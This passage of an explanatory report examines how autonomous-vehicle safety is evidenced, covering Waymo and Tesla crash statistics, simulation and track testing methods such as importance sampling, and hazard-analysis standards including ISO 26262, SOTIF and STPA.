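Waymo supplies both the crash reports and the mileage, and the IIHS study relies on them too. Two of that study's three authors had also written a checklist of good practice for such studies with Waymo researchers. But hiding an injury crash would be risky for Waymo, because the other people involved can report it and NHTSA can impose penalties. Waymo also publishes the federal case numbers behind its figures, so outsiders can check how it classified the crashes. They can't check the mileage in the same way, but an error there would cancel an 82 percent reduction only if Waymo's cars had driven less than a fifth of the distance it claims.

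The written crash accounts are less reliable. Jang compared them with the fixed fields that companies also fill in. The accounts left out the airbag in at least 20 of the 112 crashes where one inflated, and left out the police in at least 237 of the 512 crashes where the form named a police agency. These omissions affect the IIHS study more than Waymo's comparison, because Waymo relies mostly on the fixed fields.

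One objection to the comparison is that the human benchmark includes drivers who were drunk, tired, texting or speeding. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect of its cars on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive drivers cover. Impaired and distracted drivers can't account for the whole difference in injury crashes. Even if they had caused half of all injury crashes while driving no miles, the human benchmark would fall only from 3.77 to about 1.9 per million miles, still nearly three times Waymo's rate.

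The objection is stronger for deaths, because so many fatal crashes involve alcohol. A city that wants to know whether robotaxis reduce injuries should compare them with everyone on its roads, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober taxi driver needs a stricter benchmark. Waymo says there is no public data for building that benchmark.

Waymo excludes freeways from the human benchmark because its cars have driven few miles on them, so the comparison is fair but doesn't cover freeway driving. Even on surface streets, the match may be imperfect. In the IIHS study, 48 percent of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Some of that gap reflects missing speed limits in the human data, but Waymo's cars probably spent more of their time on slow streets. Crashes there tend to be less severe, which would make Waymo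 look better.

**The total mixes many software versions.** Waymo says that splitting the miles would leave too few in each part for firm conclusions, and that recent miles dominate because the fleet has grown so quickly. The sample-size argument holds for serious injuries, with only three cases in the whole record, but is less convincing for injuries of any kind. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would have about 11 injury crashes in four weeks. If a bad update doubled the rate, there would be about 21, enough to cause concern. The same update would raise the cumulative rate only from 0.67 to 0.71 per million miles, which hardly anyone would notice. Waymo could publish monthly rates for these crashes without waiting for more data.

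### Tesla's driverless service

Tesla's record supports much weaker conclusions. The company reportedly claims 3.11 million driverless miles without an injury, and its service reportedly accounts for 43 crash reports to NHTSA. That works out to about 14 reports per million miles, but this is a crash rate only if both numbers cover the same cars over the same dates. Reports can also include cars with a safety driver on board, and several reports may describe one crash. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal records and ended up with 977 incidents.

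Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of AI incidents depends on how readily people report them, how much a system is used and how often it causes harm. A rise in Tesla's reports could come from any of the three.

Tesla's claim of no injury crashes in 3.11 million miles is a good sign if it is right and complete. At the average human benchmark that Waymo uses, about 12 injury crashes would be expected over that distance, so a count of zero would be very unlikely for a fleet no safer than human drivers on those streets. It would not show that Tesla's cars are as safe as Waymo's. A fleet with Waymo's injury rate would be expected to have about two injury crashes over the same distance, with about a 1 in 8 chance of none. The distance is also far too short to draw any conclusions about deaths.

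Outsiders could test the claim if Tesla published its mileage by month and city and reported unsupervised miles separately. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require this from every company. They also want the federal form to distinguish remote workers who give advice from those who steer. Finally, they want NHTSA to stop companies from blacking out entire crash accounts.

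## Tests in simulation and on closed tracks

A fleet builds up a crash record only by driving on public roads, where its mistakes can hurt people. In simulation or on a closed track, engineers can repeatedly test whether a car stops for a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars, without putting a real pedestrian at risk. Track tests use a real car with real brakes, but they are slow and need a dummy for the pedestrian. Engineers can run millions of simulated tests, but the car encounters only what someone has modeled.

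### Testing a single situation

Engineers call a short, well-defined driving situation a scenario. Liu and colleagues, mostly at the University of Michigan, explain how to test an autonomous car in a scenario where another car cuts in front of it.

Two numbers describe each cut-in: the gap between the cars when the other car starts to move across, and the difference between their speeds. The other car then keeps a constant speed. Recordings of 11,701 cut-ins in real traffic show which combinations occur in practice.

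The two numbers also determine how hard the automated car has to brake. If it is closing at v metres per second on a car d metres ahead and brakes at once, it needs a deceleration of v²/(2d). With a 10-metre gap, a closing speed of 5 metres per second requires gentle braking of 1.25 metres per second squared. A closing speed of 10 requires 5, which is fairly firm, and a closing speed of 15 requires 11.25, which is more than most cars can manage on a dry road.

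Liu and colleagues compare the braking each case requires with how hard human drivers braked in the recorded cut-ins. A case is high-risk if it requires harder braking than about 99 percent of those drivers used, and infeasible if it requires harder braking than any of them used. They leave out infeasible and trivial cases, and choose more high-risk cases than easier ones.

The car is tested on each case three times, because its response can vary from run to run. It fails a case if it collides in any run, and it fails the whole scenario if it fails any case. Three runs can still miss an occasional failure, since a car that crashes in 10 percent of runs of a particular case has a 73 percent chance of getting through all three.

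Testers have to weight each scenario's failure rate by how often the scenario occurs, because a pass or fail alone doesn't show how much it matters on the road. Suppose a car crashes in 2 percent of medium-risk cut-ins, which happen once every 1,000 miles, and in 20 percent of high-risk ones, which happen once every 100,000 miles. The medium-risk cut-ins would cause 20 crashes per million miles and the high-risk ones only 2, so an engineer who looked only at the failure percentages would work on the smaller problem first.

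### Making rare dangers common

A car that drives around a realistic simulated town meets danger as rarely as it would on real roads, so most of the computing goes on uneventful trips. Importance sampling is a statistical method for avoiding this waste. Testers make dangerous events much more common than they really are, then correct each result for the change:

Weight of a result = its true probability / its probability in the test

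Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the car on 1 trip in 10,000, and the car hits her in 5 percent of those cases. The true rate is 5 crashes per million trips, so a realistic simulation would need about 4 million trips to produce 20 crashes.

The testers instead make a pedestrian step out on half of all trips. In 800 trips she steps out about 400 times, and the car hits her about 20 times. She is 5,000 times as likely to step out in the test as in reality, so each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. The 20 crashes add up to 0.004 of a crash in 800 trips, or 5 crashes per million trips. This estimate is as precise as one from 4 million realistic trips.

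Testers have to find out from another source how often pedestrians really step out. If it happens five times as often as they believe, the real crash rate is five times their estimate, and the test would not reveal the error.

The method also saves work only on dangers that the testers have made common. Suppose the car has a second fault that causes a crash on 1 in 100,000 of the trips when nobody steps out. The true rate is now about 15 crashes per million trips. But the test includes only about 400 trips when nobody steps out, so there is a 99.6 percent chance that the fault never appears and the estimate stays near 5. If it does appear, that one crash counts double and raises the estimate above 2,500. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average over many repeats of the test, but almost every one is about a third of the true rate.

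### Training the traffic to be dangerous

In real traffic, every nearby vehicle can brake, accelerate or change lanes at any moment, and most combinations of these moves are harmless, so testers have no single event to make more frequent. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when a surrounding vehicle should do something dangerous, and what it should do. The other vehicles drive normally. The researchers rewarded the network for making the estimated crash rate more precise, so it earned no reward for causing crashes that would hardly ever happen in reality.

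To address the curse of rarity, the researchers deleted the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the rest together. In one comparison, this removed 99.3 percent of the time steps. A network trained on all the data made no progress, while one trained on the remaining 0.7 percent learned to cause crashes.

On a simulated two-lane highway, estimating the automated car's crash rate to within 30 percent took 190 million short tests in realistic traffic and an average of 91,000 in the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. About 1 test in 300 ended in a crash in the trained traffic, compared with 1 in 6 million in realistic traffic. After weighting, the two methods gave matching crash rates, types and severities. For 25-kilometre trips, the reduction in testing was about 940-fold.

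Feng and colleagues then tested a real car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving system Autoware. It drove among simulated vehicles on a highway track and at Mcity, the University of Michigan's urban test track. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on the highway track and 117 at Mcity, and estimated that they would have needed more than 20 million tests at each with realistic traffic.

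The match between the two methods is good evidence that the weighting works. But both methods used the same model of human driving, so the match doesn't show that the realistic simulation was in fact realistic. The track tests added real steering and brakes, but with no real vehicles nearby, they couldn't show whether the car's sensors would detect one. The study also left out weather.

In *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), Mcity announced that outside researchers would soon be able to run such tests remotely. It has since made the method part of a proposed safety test for automated cars.

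### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

To test its cars in dangerous situations, Waymo used police files to reconstruct fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, part of the area where it ran its taxi service (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, 2021). According to Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021), the researchers left out crashes its cars would not have faced, such as those outside the operational design domain.

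That left 72 crashes. The researchers replaced one human-driven vehicle at a time with a simulated Waymo car. Sometimes it replaced the initiator, whose unexpected move led to the crash, and sometimes the responder, who had to react. The counts in the second row come from the percentages that Scanlon and colleagues report.

| Driver replaced | Simulations | Collision avoided | Collision less severe | Little changed |
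|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

In all three of the simulations where little changed, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo car.

The perfect score in the initiator simulations is weak evidence of how the car copes in an emergency. If the original driver caused a crash by running a red light, the car prevents it just by stopping at the light. This is a real benefit, because people do run red lights. The responder simulations test skill better, because someone else creates the danger.

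Scanlon and colleagues warn against treating the results as a full estimate of safety. Their sample contains only crashes that human drivers had, and an automated fleet may have different kinds. For example, Cruise's taxi pulled over with a woman underneath it, and no police file from 2008 describes a car doing that.

They also ran each simulation only once, although a speed estimated from a police report could easily be wrong by a few miles per hour. Volvo's engineers handled such uncertainty better when they replayed the Tempe crash with 20 variations of how the pedestrian walked. The sample was also small. Even if the 52 crashes were a random sample of all similar ones, success in all 52 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5.6 percent.

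Waymo also tests its software on thousands of other scenarios because, as Scanlon and colleagues note, engineers who judged it only by a small set of crashes might end up fitting it to those crashes.

### An attentive driver as the pass mark

The drivers in Chandler had all been in fatal crashes, so they are an easy standard to beat. A later Waymo study, *Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system*, uses a stricter standard called NIEON, a computer model of an unimpaired driver who is always watching the danger. The researchers tested both the model and Waymo's car in the responder's place in the Chandler crashes. They left out crashes in which another vehicle hit the responder from behind, because the responder could have done little about them.

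A model of an attentive driver can set a pass mark for an automated car, which must avoid at least as many collisions as the model driver would. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 25 mph. A model driver who takes a second to start braking hits her just before stopping, so an automated car that starts braking within half a second stops in time and passes the test.

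The pass mark depends heavily on the reaction time researchers choose for the model driver. A model driver that takes a second and a half to react hits the person in its path at about 20 mph, so an automated car that hit her at 15 mph would count as an improvement.

The model driver also starts from whatever the automated car was doing before the danger appeared. If the car had been doing 35 mph, the model driver would start at 35 mph too. With a one-second reaction time, the model driver would hit her at about 30 mph, while the automated car would hit her at about 19 mph. The car passes again, even though an attentive driver who had been doing 25 mph would barely have touched her. The model therefore tests only the emergency response. It can't show whether 17 mph was too fast outside the school in Santa Monica, because the model driver would also have been doing 17 mph.

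### A driving test run by outsiders

In October 2026 Liu and colleagues proposed that independent organisations test automated cars before companies deploy them widely. They had released an earlier version of the proposal in May 2025. They want to measure "behavioural safety", meaning whether a car with no broken parts makes safe decisions around other road users. Testers would treat the car as a black box, so a company wouldn't have to reveal its software.

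The first part resembles a driving licence test and covers basic skills one at a time, in the way described for cut-ins. In the second part, the car drives whole laps through simulated traffic, and importance sampling estimates its crash rate.

Liu and colleagues tried both parts on Autoware in a simulated version of Mcity. Autoware passed the tests for 6 of the 14 skills. The table shows some of the results, with collision counts calculated from the published percentages.

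| Situation | Runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle cuts in | 108 | 0 |
| Pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 150 | 0 |
| Pedestrian crosses elsewhere | 99 | 78 |
| Oncoming vehicle strays into the lane | 153 | 109 |
| Vehicle merges into a roundabout | 222 | 102 |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 273 | 7 |

Autoware hit most of the pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk, even though the researchers had bypassed its perception software and given it the exact position of everyone on the road. Uber's software in Tempe also handled such pedestrians badly, but its problems began with perception.

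A car could avoid most collisions by hardly moving, so the researchers also grade how cautious it is. In 93 percent of runs at the crosswalk, Autoware waited several seconds after the pedestrian had cleared its path. Such caution can also cause crashes if a driver behind expects the car to move.

In the second part, Autoware drove about 3,500 simulated laps. Its estimated crash rate was one per 330 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's. Their result shows that the test can identify a very unsafe system, but a regulator would also need it to tell a car slightly worse than human drivers from one slightly better.

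The laps also exposed faults that nobody had been looking for. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout, Autoware replanned its path and then froze. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a precise arrangement, so a tester working through a list of standard scenarios could easily have missed it. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. In another case, Autoware stopped in the middle of a junction for a car facing a red light, because it ignored traffic lights when predicting what other vehicles would do.

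On the real track, the researchers tested a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5, this time with its own sensors. In some tests a dummy car turned across its path, and in others a dummy child crossed the road. The Tesla passed all ten cases at a starting speed of about 20 mph. Ten passes are still compatible with a failure rate as high as 26 percent. The researchers describe these tests as a demonstration of the method.

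### Whether one pass predicts the next

Nobody can test every possible gap and speed, so Liu and colleagues assume that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. They apply this assumption to a wider range around easy cases than around hard ones, and their confidence that a car has mastered a skill depends on it.

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that automated cars often break assumptions of this kind. A car that can brake in time when another vehicle cuts in 10 metres ahead should also cope with one that cuts in 15 metres ahead at the same speed. But if the software brakes at 10 metres and swerves at 15, the car may succeed at 10 metres and fail at 15. Li and colleagues also expect a car that completes a manoeuvre to complete it when it starts partway through. They tested eight openly available driving systems, and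 most failed to meet these expectations.

They conclude that testing can't yet give strong enough guarantees, and recommend designing driving software to be consistent from the start. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) adds that safety-critical tasks need failure rates of around one per 100 million hours, which he considers impossible with current AI components. That rate is about 1/27 of the death rate from human driving at 25 mph, so a car could fall short of his standard and still kill fewer people than human drivers do.

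The criticism is strongest when testers conclude from a few passes that a car is safe in a whole range of situations. They can estimate a crash rate from random samples even if the car behaves inconsistently, because its failures turn up in the samples at the rate they occur. But this takes many more runs and gives only an average rate, which doesn't show which situations are safe.

Li and colleagues also criticise tests that are unfair or too easy. Even an excellent system will fail if another vehicle cuts in too close for any car to brake in time. A test is too easy if the car reaches a green light and drives through at a steady speed, because it passes whether or not its software detected the light. Liu and colleagues address unfair tests by dropping infeasible cases, although they judge feasibility by what human drivers did rather than by what the tested car's brakes can do.

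### Checking the simulator against the road

A count of simulated miles is weak evidence of safety unless there is also evidence that the simulator resembles real roads. For example, if no simulated pedestrian ever steps out from between parked cars, a car that can't stop for one could drive a billion simulated miles without hitting anyone.

The Michigan group checked its simulated human drivers against crash records. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan, and the mix of crash types was similar to that in Ann Arbor. The match is encouraging, but Liu and colleagues had tuned the simulator to produce it. Their simulated drivers crash because they occasionally ignore a nearby vehicle, and the researchers adjusted the chances of such errors until the types of crash matched the real statistics. A stronger check would be to tune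 the simulator on one city and see whether it predicts the crashes in another.

Matching human crashes also doesn't show that simulated people would treat an automated car as real people do. A driver who sees a robotaxi hesitate might wait for it or cut in front. Liu and colleagues had no real measurements to compare with their simulated traffic density and speeds. Data that Mcity collects from sensors at junctions in Ann Arbor and Detroit could help fill such gaps.

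Simulated sensors are harder to check, but the tests of Autoware did not depend on them because they left out perception. A car could score well in such a test and still fail to detect a woman pushing a bicycle at night. Engineers can test for this by recreating a scene on a track and in simulation, then comparing what the software detects in each. Liu and colleagues report that Autoware's crashes on the track were consistent with those in simulation, but neither test used its perception software, and they give no crash rate for the track.

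The best evidence that a simulation was right comes from what later happens on the road. In the Chandler simulations, the only crashes that Waymo's car did not change were ones where another vehicle hit it from behind. On real roads, too, Waymo's advantage over human drivers is much smaller in front-to-rear crashes than in crashes at intersections. This is consistent with the simulations, but the comparison is rough because the software, cities and crash severity differ. A company could test its simulations much better by publishing the crash rate it predicts for a new city before it starts driving there.

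### Measuring what the tests cover

Testers also need to know how much their tests leave out. Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, varied five things, including the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance between the two, and divided each into five to nine steps. They ran 1,024 simulated tests and reported covering 100 percent of the range they set out to explore.

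Shekar and Arab counted each step as covered once any test had used it. By that measure, nine well-chosen tests would be enough for a perfect score. But the steps can combine in 15,120 ways, and 1,024 tests can cover at most 7 percent of those. This matters because danger usually comes from a combination, such as a fast car and a short distance. More usefully, they also report testing 87 percent of the combinations they had identified as critical.

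Even tests with a perfect score on combinations would cover only the features that somebody thought to vary. None of the five varies clothing, for example, so the tests could not have revealed the trouble Koopman's team found with people in bright yellow.

Crash statistics give a rough outside check of how much a test covers. The types of crash in the Michigan skills test made up 63.3 percent of those reported in the surrounding county in 2021. But a type such as "pedestrian" is very broad, and Autoware's results at a crosswalk differed from its results away from one.

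Companies that already drive on public roads could measure the gap more directly by recording how often their cars meet a situation unlike anything in the test library, and publishing that rate by city. If the rate stayed high after millions of miles on the road, the library would still be missing much of what happens there, however many simulated miles the company had run.

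## Hazard analysis when nothing has broken

Engineers can put a dangerous situation into a test library only if someone has thought of it. They use hazard analysis to find such situations by studying the design, ideally before the car has driven. In the car industry's older methods, engineers start by asking what happens when a part fails. They would probably have missed the Cruise crash in San Francisco that way, because investigators found no broken part that could explain why the taxi drove on with a woman underneath.

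### Rating a failure under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic parts or their software. Engineers list how each function of the car could malfunction and the driving situations where that would matter. They then rate each combination on three scales, as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure is how often the car is in that driving situation, from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently). Controllability is how easily a driver could avoid the harm, from C0 (easily) to C3 (with difficulty or not at all).

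The sum of the three numbers determines the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which sets how strictly engineers must develop the function. A sum of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, the strictest. If the sum is below 7 or any of the three numbers is zero, the company's ordinary quality management is enough.

Loss of braking in city traffic gets the top rating on every scale. A car without brakes at 30 mph could kill a pedestrian, so the severity is S3. Cars spend much of their driving time in city traffic, so the exposure is E4. Too few drivers could avoid a collision by steering or pulling the parking brake, so the controllability is C3. The three ratings add up to 10, which means level D.

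The level determines how rare engineers have to make brake failures, but the rating doesn't include how often the brakes actually fail. At level D, the standard's target is less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. A million cars each driving an hour a day would then have fewer than four such failures a year. Level D also calls for more thorough software testing and more independent reviewers. According to *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020), engineers turn each rated hazard into a safety goal, such as "the car must not lose its braking", and derive the requirements for every part from that goal.

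### Controllability without a driver

*On the Application of ISO 26262* describes controllability as the ability of an average driver, fit to drive and with standard training, to avoid the harm. From Level 3 upwards, the controllability rating generally rises to C3, because the person on board may be blind or may never have learned to drive. The table shows the effect, with illustrative ratings in the last two rows.

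| Failure in city traffic | Severity | Exposure | Controllability with a driver | Level with a driver | Level without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All braking lost | S3 | E4 | C3 | D | D |
| Half the braking force lost | S3 | E4 | C2 | C | D |
| Steering pulls gently to one side | S3 | E4 | C1 | B | D |

The stricter levels are justified. When the steering pulls to one side, a human driver corrects it almost without thinking. In a driverless car, the automated driving system has to make that correction, so engineers have to build the system to a high standard. But if nearly every serious failure gets level D, the rating no longer helps engineers decide which failures to work on first.

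The standard can still be useful for a driverless vehicle with a narrow job. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) applies it to an unsupervised vehicle that shields roadworks on a motorway's hard shoulder. Such a vehicle meets far fewer kinds of situation than a city taxi, so a list of those situations is more likely to be complete.

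*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes basing controllability on two properties, transferability and predictability. Engineers would support their scores with evidence such as tests with deliberately injected faults and studies of human observers. A reviewer could then check why a hazard got its rating, which is hard when the form contains only a rating such as "C3".

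*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a more basic problem with ISO 26262, which implicitly treats a system as safe if it perfectly carries out its design. Cruise's taxi pulled over in response to a side impact, as its designers intended. The paper also notes that the industry tends to judge hazards one at a time. If a company accepted 1,000 hazards because each would kill only one person per 10 billion miles, together they would kill one per 10 million miles, about nine times the rate for American drivers.

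### ISO 21448 and the four areas

ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that is working as built. It defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk caused by limits in the system's design, which it calls functional insufficiencies. For example, a sensor's range may be too short, or the specification may be incomplete.

An insufficiency does no harm until something on the road, called a triggering condition in the standard, exposes it. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a cruise control whose radar doesn't cover enough of the side on bends. The cruise control works well on a straight road, but on a bend the radar misses a slower car ahead and the cruise control doesn't slow down, although every part is working. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), when software misses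 an object, the triggering condition includes both the object and whatever made it hard to detect, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance.

The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas. The examples here are illustrative.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Area 1: a pedestrian crosses at a signal in daylight and the car stops | Area 4: a carnival float that nobody has tested, but that the car would handle well |
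| **Hazardous** | Area 2: a slower car on a bend is outside the radar's view | Area 3: clothing that the software can't detect, before anyone has found out |

Engineers try to shrink the two hazardous areas. When Koopman's team found that a perception system had trouble with people wearing bright yellow, that scenario moved from area 3 to area 2. A successful repair would move it to area 1.

The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out. Suppose one known scenario happens once every 10,000 miles and ends in a crash 1 time in 100, so it causes one crash per million miles. If 500 unknown scenarios each happen once in a billion miles and end in a crash half the time, together they cause a quarter as many crashes as the known one.

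### Finding the triggering conditions

Engineers begin the SOTIF procedure with the car's specification and look for behaviour that could cause harm, such as braking for no reason. They can reuse the hazards they found under ISO 26262, but they don't use the ASIL, according to *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023). Instead they set an acceptance criterion, a limit on how much risk may remain.

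According to Betschinske and colleagues' summary of the standard, engineers can drop a behaviour from the analysis at this stage if each hazard it leads to is either generally controllable or harmless. A driver can often override a car that starts to drift out of its lane, so engineers have much less reason to drop that behaviour when the car has no driver.

Next, they search for insufficiencies and the conditions that would trigger them. If the risk is too high, they improve the design or restrict its use. In the radar example, they could fit a sensor with a wider view or stop the cruise control from working on sharp bends. They then test area 2 with scenarios built from the triggering conditions, a step that *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes. For area 3, engineers explore real roads and run long fleet tests, and after release they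 have to keep checking their estimate of the remaining risk. The standard suggests 16 methods for estimating that risk, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), but sets no limit on how many hazardous scenarios are acceptable or how often they may occur.

*Triggering Conditions Analysis* adds only one triggering condition at a time in its first round, so that causes are easy to identify. That is a sensible start, but it can miss crashes that require two conditions together. Cruise's taxi drove on because its software wrongly recorded a side impact and its map mislabelled the edge of the lane. With either error alone, it would have stayed where it was, so testing them separately in that lane would have missed the problem.

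### STPA: accidents as failures of control

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the commands that people and software give, rather than with parts or road conditions. In STPA, an accident is a failure to keep a system within safe limits, whether or not anything broke. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software was meant to shut off the engines on landing. When the legs unfolded, their sensors gave a false signal, and the software shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground. Engineers had expected the false signal, but nobody had put it in the software requirements. Two Amazon drones in Oregon crashed in much the same way, when false lidar readings made their software register a landing in mid-air.

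The method has four steps, which the command to pull over after a collision can illustrate.

**Losses and hazards.** The loss to prevent is death or injury. One hazard is that the car moves while a person is underneath it or touching it. Another is that the car is stopped in a lane where traffic may hit it.

Analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. The driving software commands the motor, brakes and steering, and the sensors report what happens around the car. Remote staff can advise the software, but they know only what the car sends them.

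To find unsafe control actions, analysts consider four ways each command could be unsafe and look for a context in which each of the four would lead to a hazard.

| Way of being unsafe | Context for "pull over" |
|---|---|
| The software doesn't give the command | The car has had a light knock and stands in a fast lane with nobody near it |
| The software gives the command | A person is under the car |
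| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car sets off before remote staff have looked at the pictures |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The car stops halfway across a cycle lane, or keeps going although something is holding back a wheel |

Pulling over is the right response in the first row but can kill someone in the second. An engineer who checked only whether the car pulls over smoothly and stops at the kerb could approve a design that drags people. Analysts then reverse each unsafe action to get a requirement. For the second row, the requirement would be that the car must not pull over while a person is underneath it.

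Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to describe the real situation at this stage, not what the software has recorded about it. The entry should therefore read "a person is under the car" rather than "the software records a side impact", which is only one way the mistake could happen. They also tell analysts to keep an unsafe action on the list even if a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may not work.

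**Causes.** The last step is to explain how the unsafe action could happen. The software may receive wrong information, as when Cruise's lidar picked up only a raised leg and the software placed the woman beside the car. It may receive correct information and fail to use it, as when a camera showed her legs throughout. The information may arrive too late, as it did for the remote staff who connected when the taxi was already pulling over. The rule may be wrong, for example if it sends the car to the kerb after every side impact. Another controller may give bad advice, like the assistant who told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals. Finally, the software may order a stop that the brakes don't carry out.

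Each cause suggests a different repair, such as a sensor that covers the space under the car or a rule that makes the car wait for remote staff. This table is much easier to fill in after the crash than before it. Still, for a command that the car gives after collisions, "after hitting a person" is an obvious context to try, and the next question is where that person is now.

### What learned components add

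In a learned component, many of the listed causes originate in training. ISO 26262 works well for hand-written software because engineers can check each line against a requirement. At level D, they are also expected to test each condition in the code that could change a decision. A neural network's code is mostly multiplication and addition, and it is the same whether the network detects pedestrians well or badly, so engineers could test every line and learn almost nothing about what the network will miss.

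The network also has no complete specification. Nobody can write down every arrangement of pixels that shows a person, so the training examples partly specify what the network should detect. ISO 21448, as quoted in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), already covers this by counting a "possibly incomplete" specification as an insufficiency. If hardly any of the examples show people lying on the road, the network may be poor at detecting people who have just been knocked down.

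A network's stated confidence can also be misleading. Suppose that during a test, a network reports 10,000 times that the space ahead is clear, each time with 99 percent confidence, and is wrong 100 times. Its confidence matches its accuracy on average. But if the test included 120 scenes with a person lying on the ground, and all 100 errors were among them, the network missed five out of six of those people while reporting 99 percent confidence. An engineer would see the problem only by checking those scenes separately.

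ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the two older standards to AI in road vehicles. A company has to derive safety requirements for the AI component from those for the whole car. It must specify and check its datasets as carefully as it would a part, test the component, and analyse how its errors could cause harm. The company also has to argue in writing that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep monitoring the component after release. The specification sets no general pass mark, so each company has to justify its own.

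In 2021, researchers at the University of York published a more detailed procedure called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Each of its six stages contributes to the written argument. The table shows the stages for a network that has to detect a person lying near the car after a collision. The figures are illustrative.

| Stage | What engineers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
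| Scope | Take a safety requirement from the whole system and assign part of it to the network | The car must not move while a person is underneath |
| Requirements | Make it measurable | Detect 99.9% of people lying within 2 metres, including at night and when only a leg is visible |
| Data | Show that the data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Include people lying against the bumper |
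| Training | Justify the type of network and how they trained it | Explain why missed people count for more than false alarms |
| Verification | Test the network on data kept apart from its development | Use people and streets that the developers never saw |
| Deployment | Check the network inside the car and plan for its errors | Keep the car still if dirt covers a camera |

Verification alone takes a lot of data. To show with 95 percent confidence that the network misses no more than 1 in 1,000 people lying against a bumper, testers need about 3,000 images with no misses. The images have to be independent, so 3,000 frames from one video wouldn't do. Few companies will have that many real pictures. The others would have to stage or simulate most of the images, and then show that the network responds to those as it would to real ones.

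AMLAS starts from safety requirements that someone else has already worked out. If the hazard analysis left out the possibility of a person under the car, a team could complete all six stages for a network that detects only people who are standing up.

### Which method finds more

Two older methods are still common in industry. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers ask how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start with an accident and work back to the combinations of events that could cause it.

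Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA. Three groups, totalling 21 students, each analysed a train door, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a different method for each system. STPA produced 44 percent of the software safety requirements the students reported, FMEA 33 percent and fault trees 23 percent. STPA also took longest, at an average of 116 minutes, compared with 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees. STPA produced about 36 percent more requirements than FMEA in total, but only 10 percent more per minute of work.

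The three shares add up to 100 percent, which suggests that the study counted a requirement again when a second method produced it. The figures therefore show which method produced the longest list, but not what fraction of all the distinct requirements each method found. The students also had little experience of safety analysis, and the study counted requirements rather than hazards.

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) counted the hazards they found with each method in a car's collision-avoidance system. One of them used FMEA and found 21, and another had earlier used STPA and found 22. Eleven of the STPA hazards matched 13 of the FMEA hazards, because two of the STPA hazards each covered two from FMEA. Only STPA found the other 11, including automatic braking set off by a false signal, and only FMEA found another eight, including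 a failed switch from automatic to manual braking.

This doesn't fit Leveson and Thomas's claim that in every comparison STPA found everything the older methods did, and more. But the study had only one analyst per method, so its results could reflect the analysts rather than the methods. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of industry experience, while the STPA analyst had five years in research.

Counts from different projects are even harder to compare. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) reports 176 hazards for a fully automated vehicle at the car-parts maker Continental, while Leveson and Thomas advise listing no more than about ten. The gap probably comes more from how finely the analysts divided their hazards than from the vehicle. The better lesson from the collision-avoidance study is that a company should use two methods and two analysts.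 *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2021) also discusses combining methods, for automatic emergency braking.

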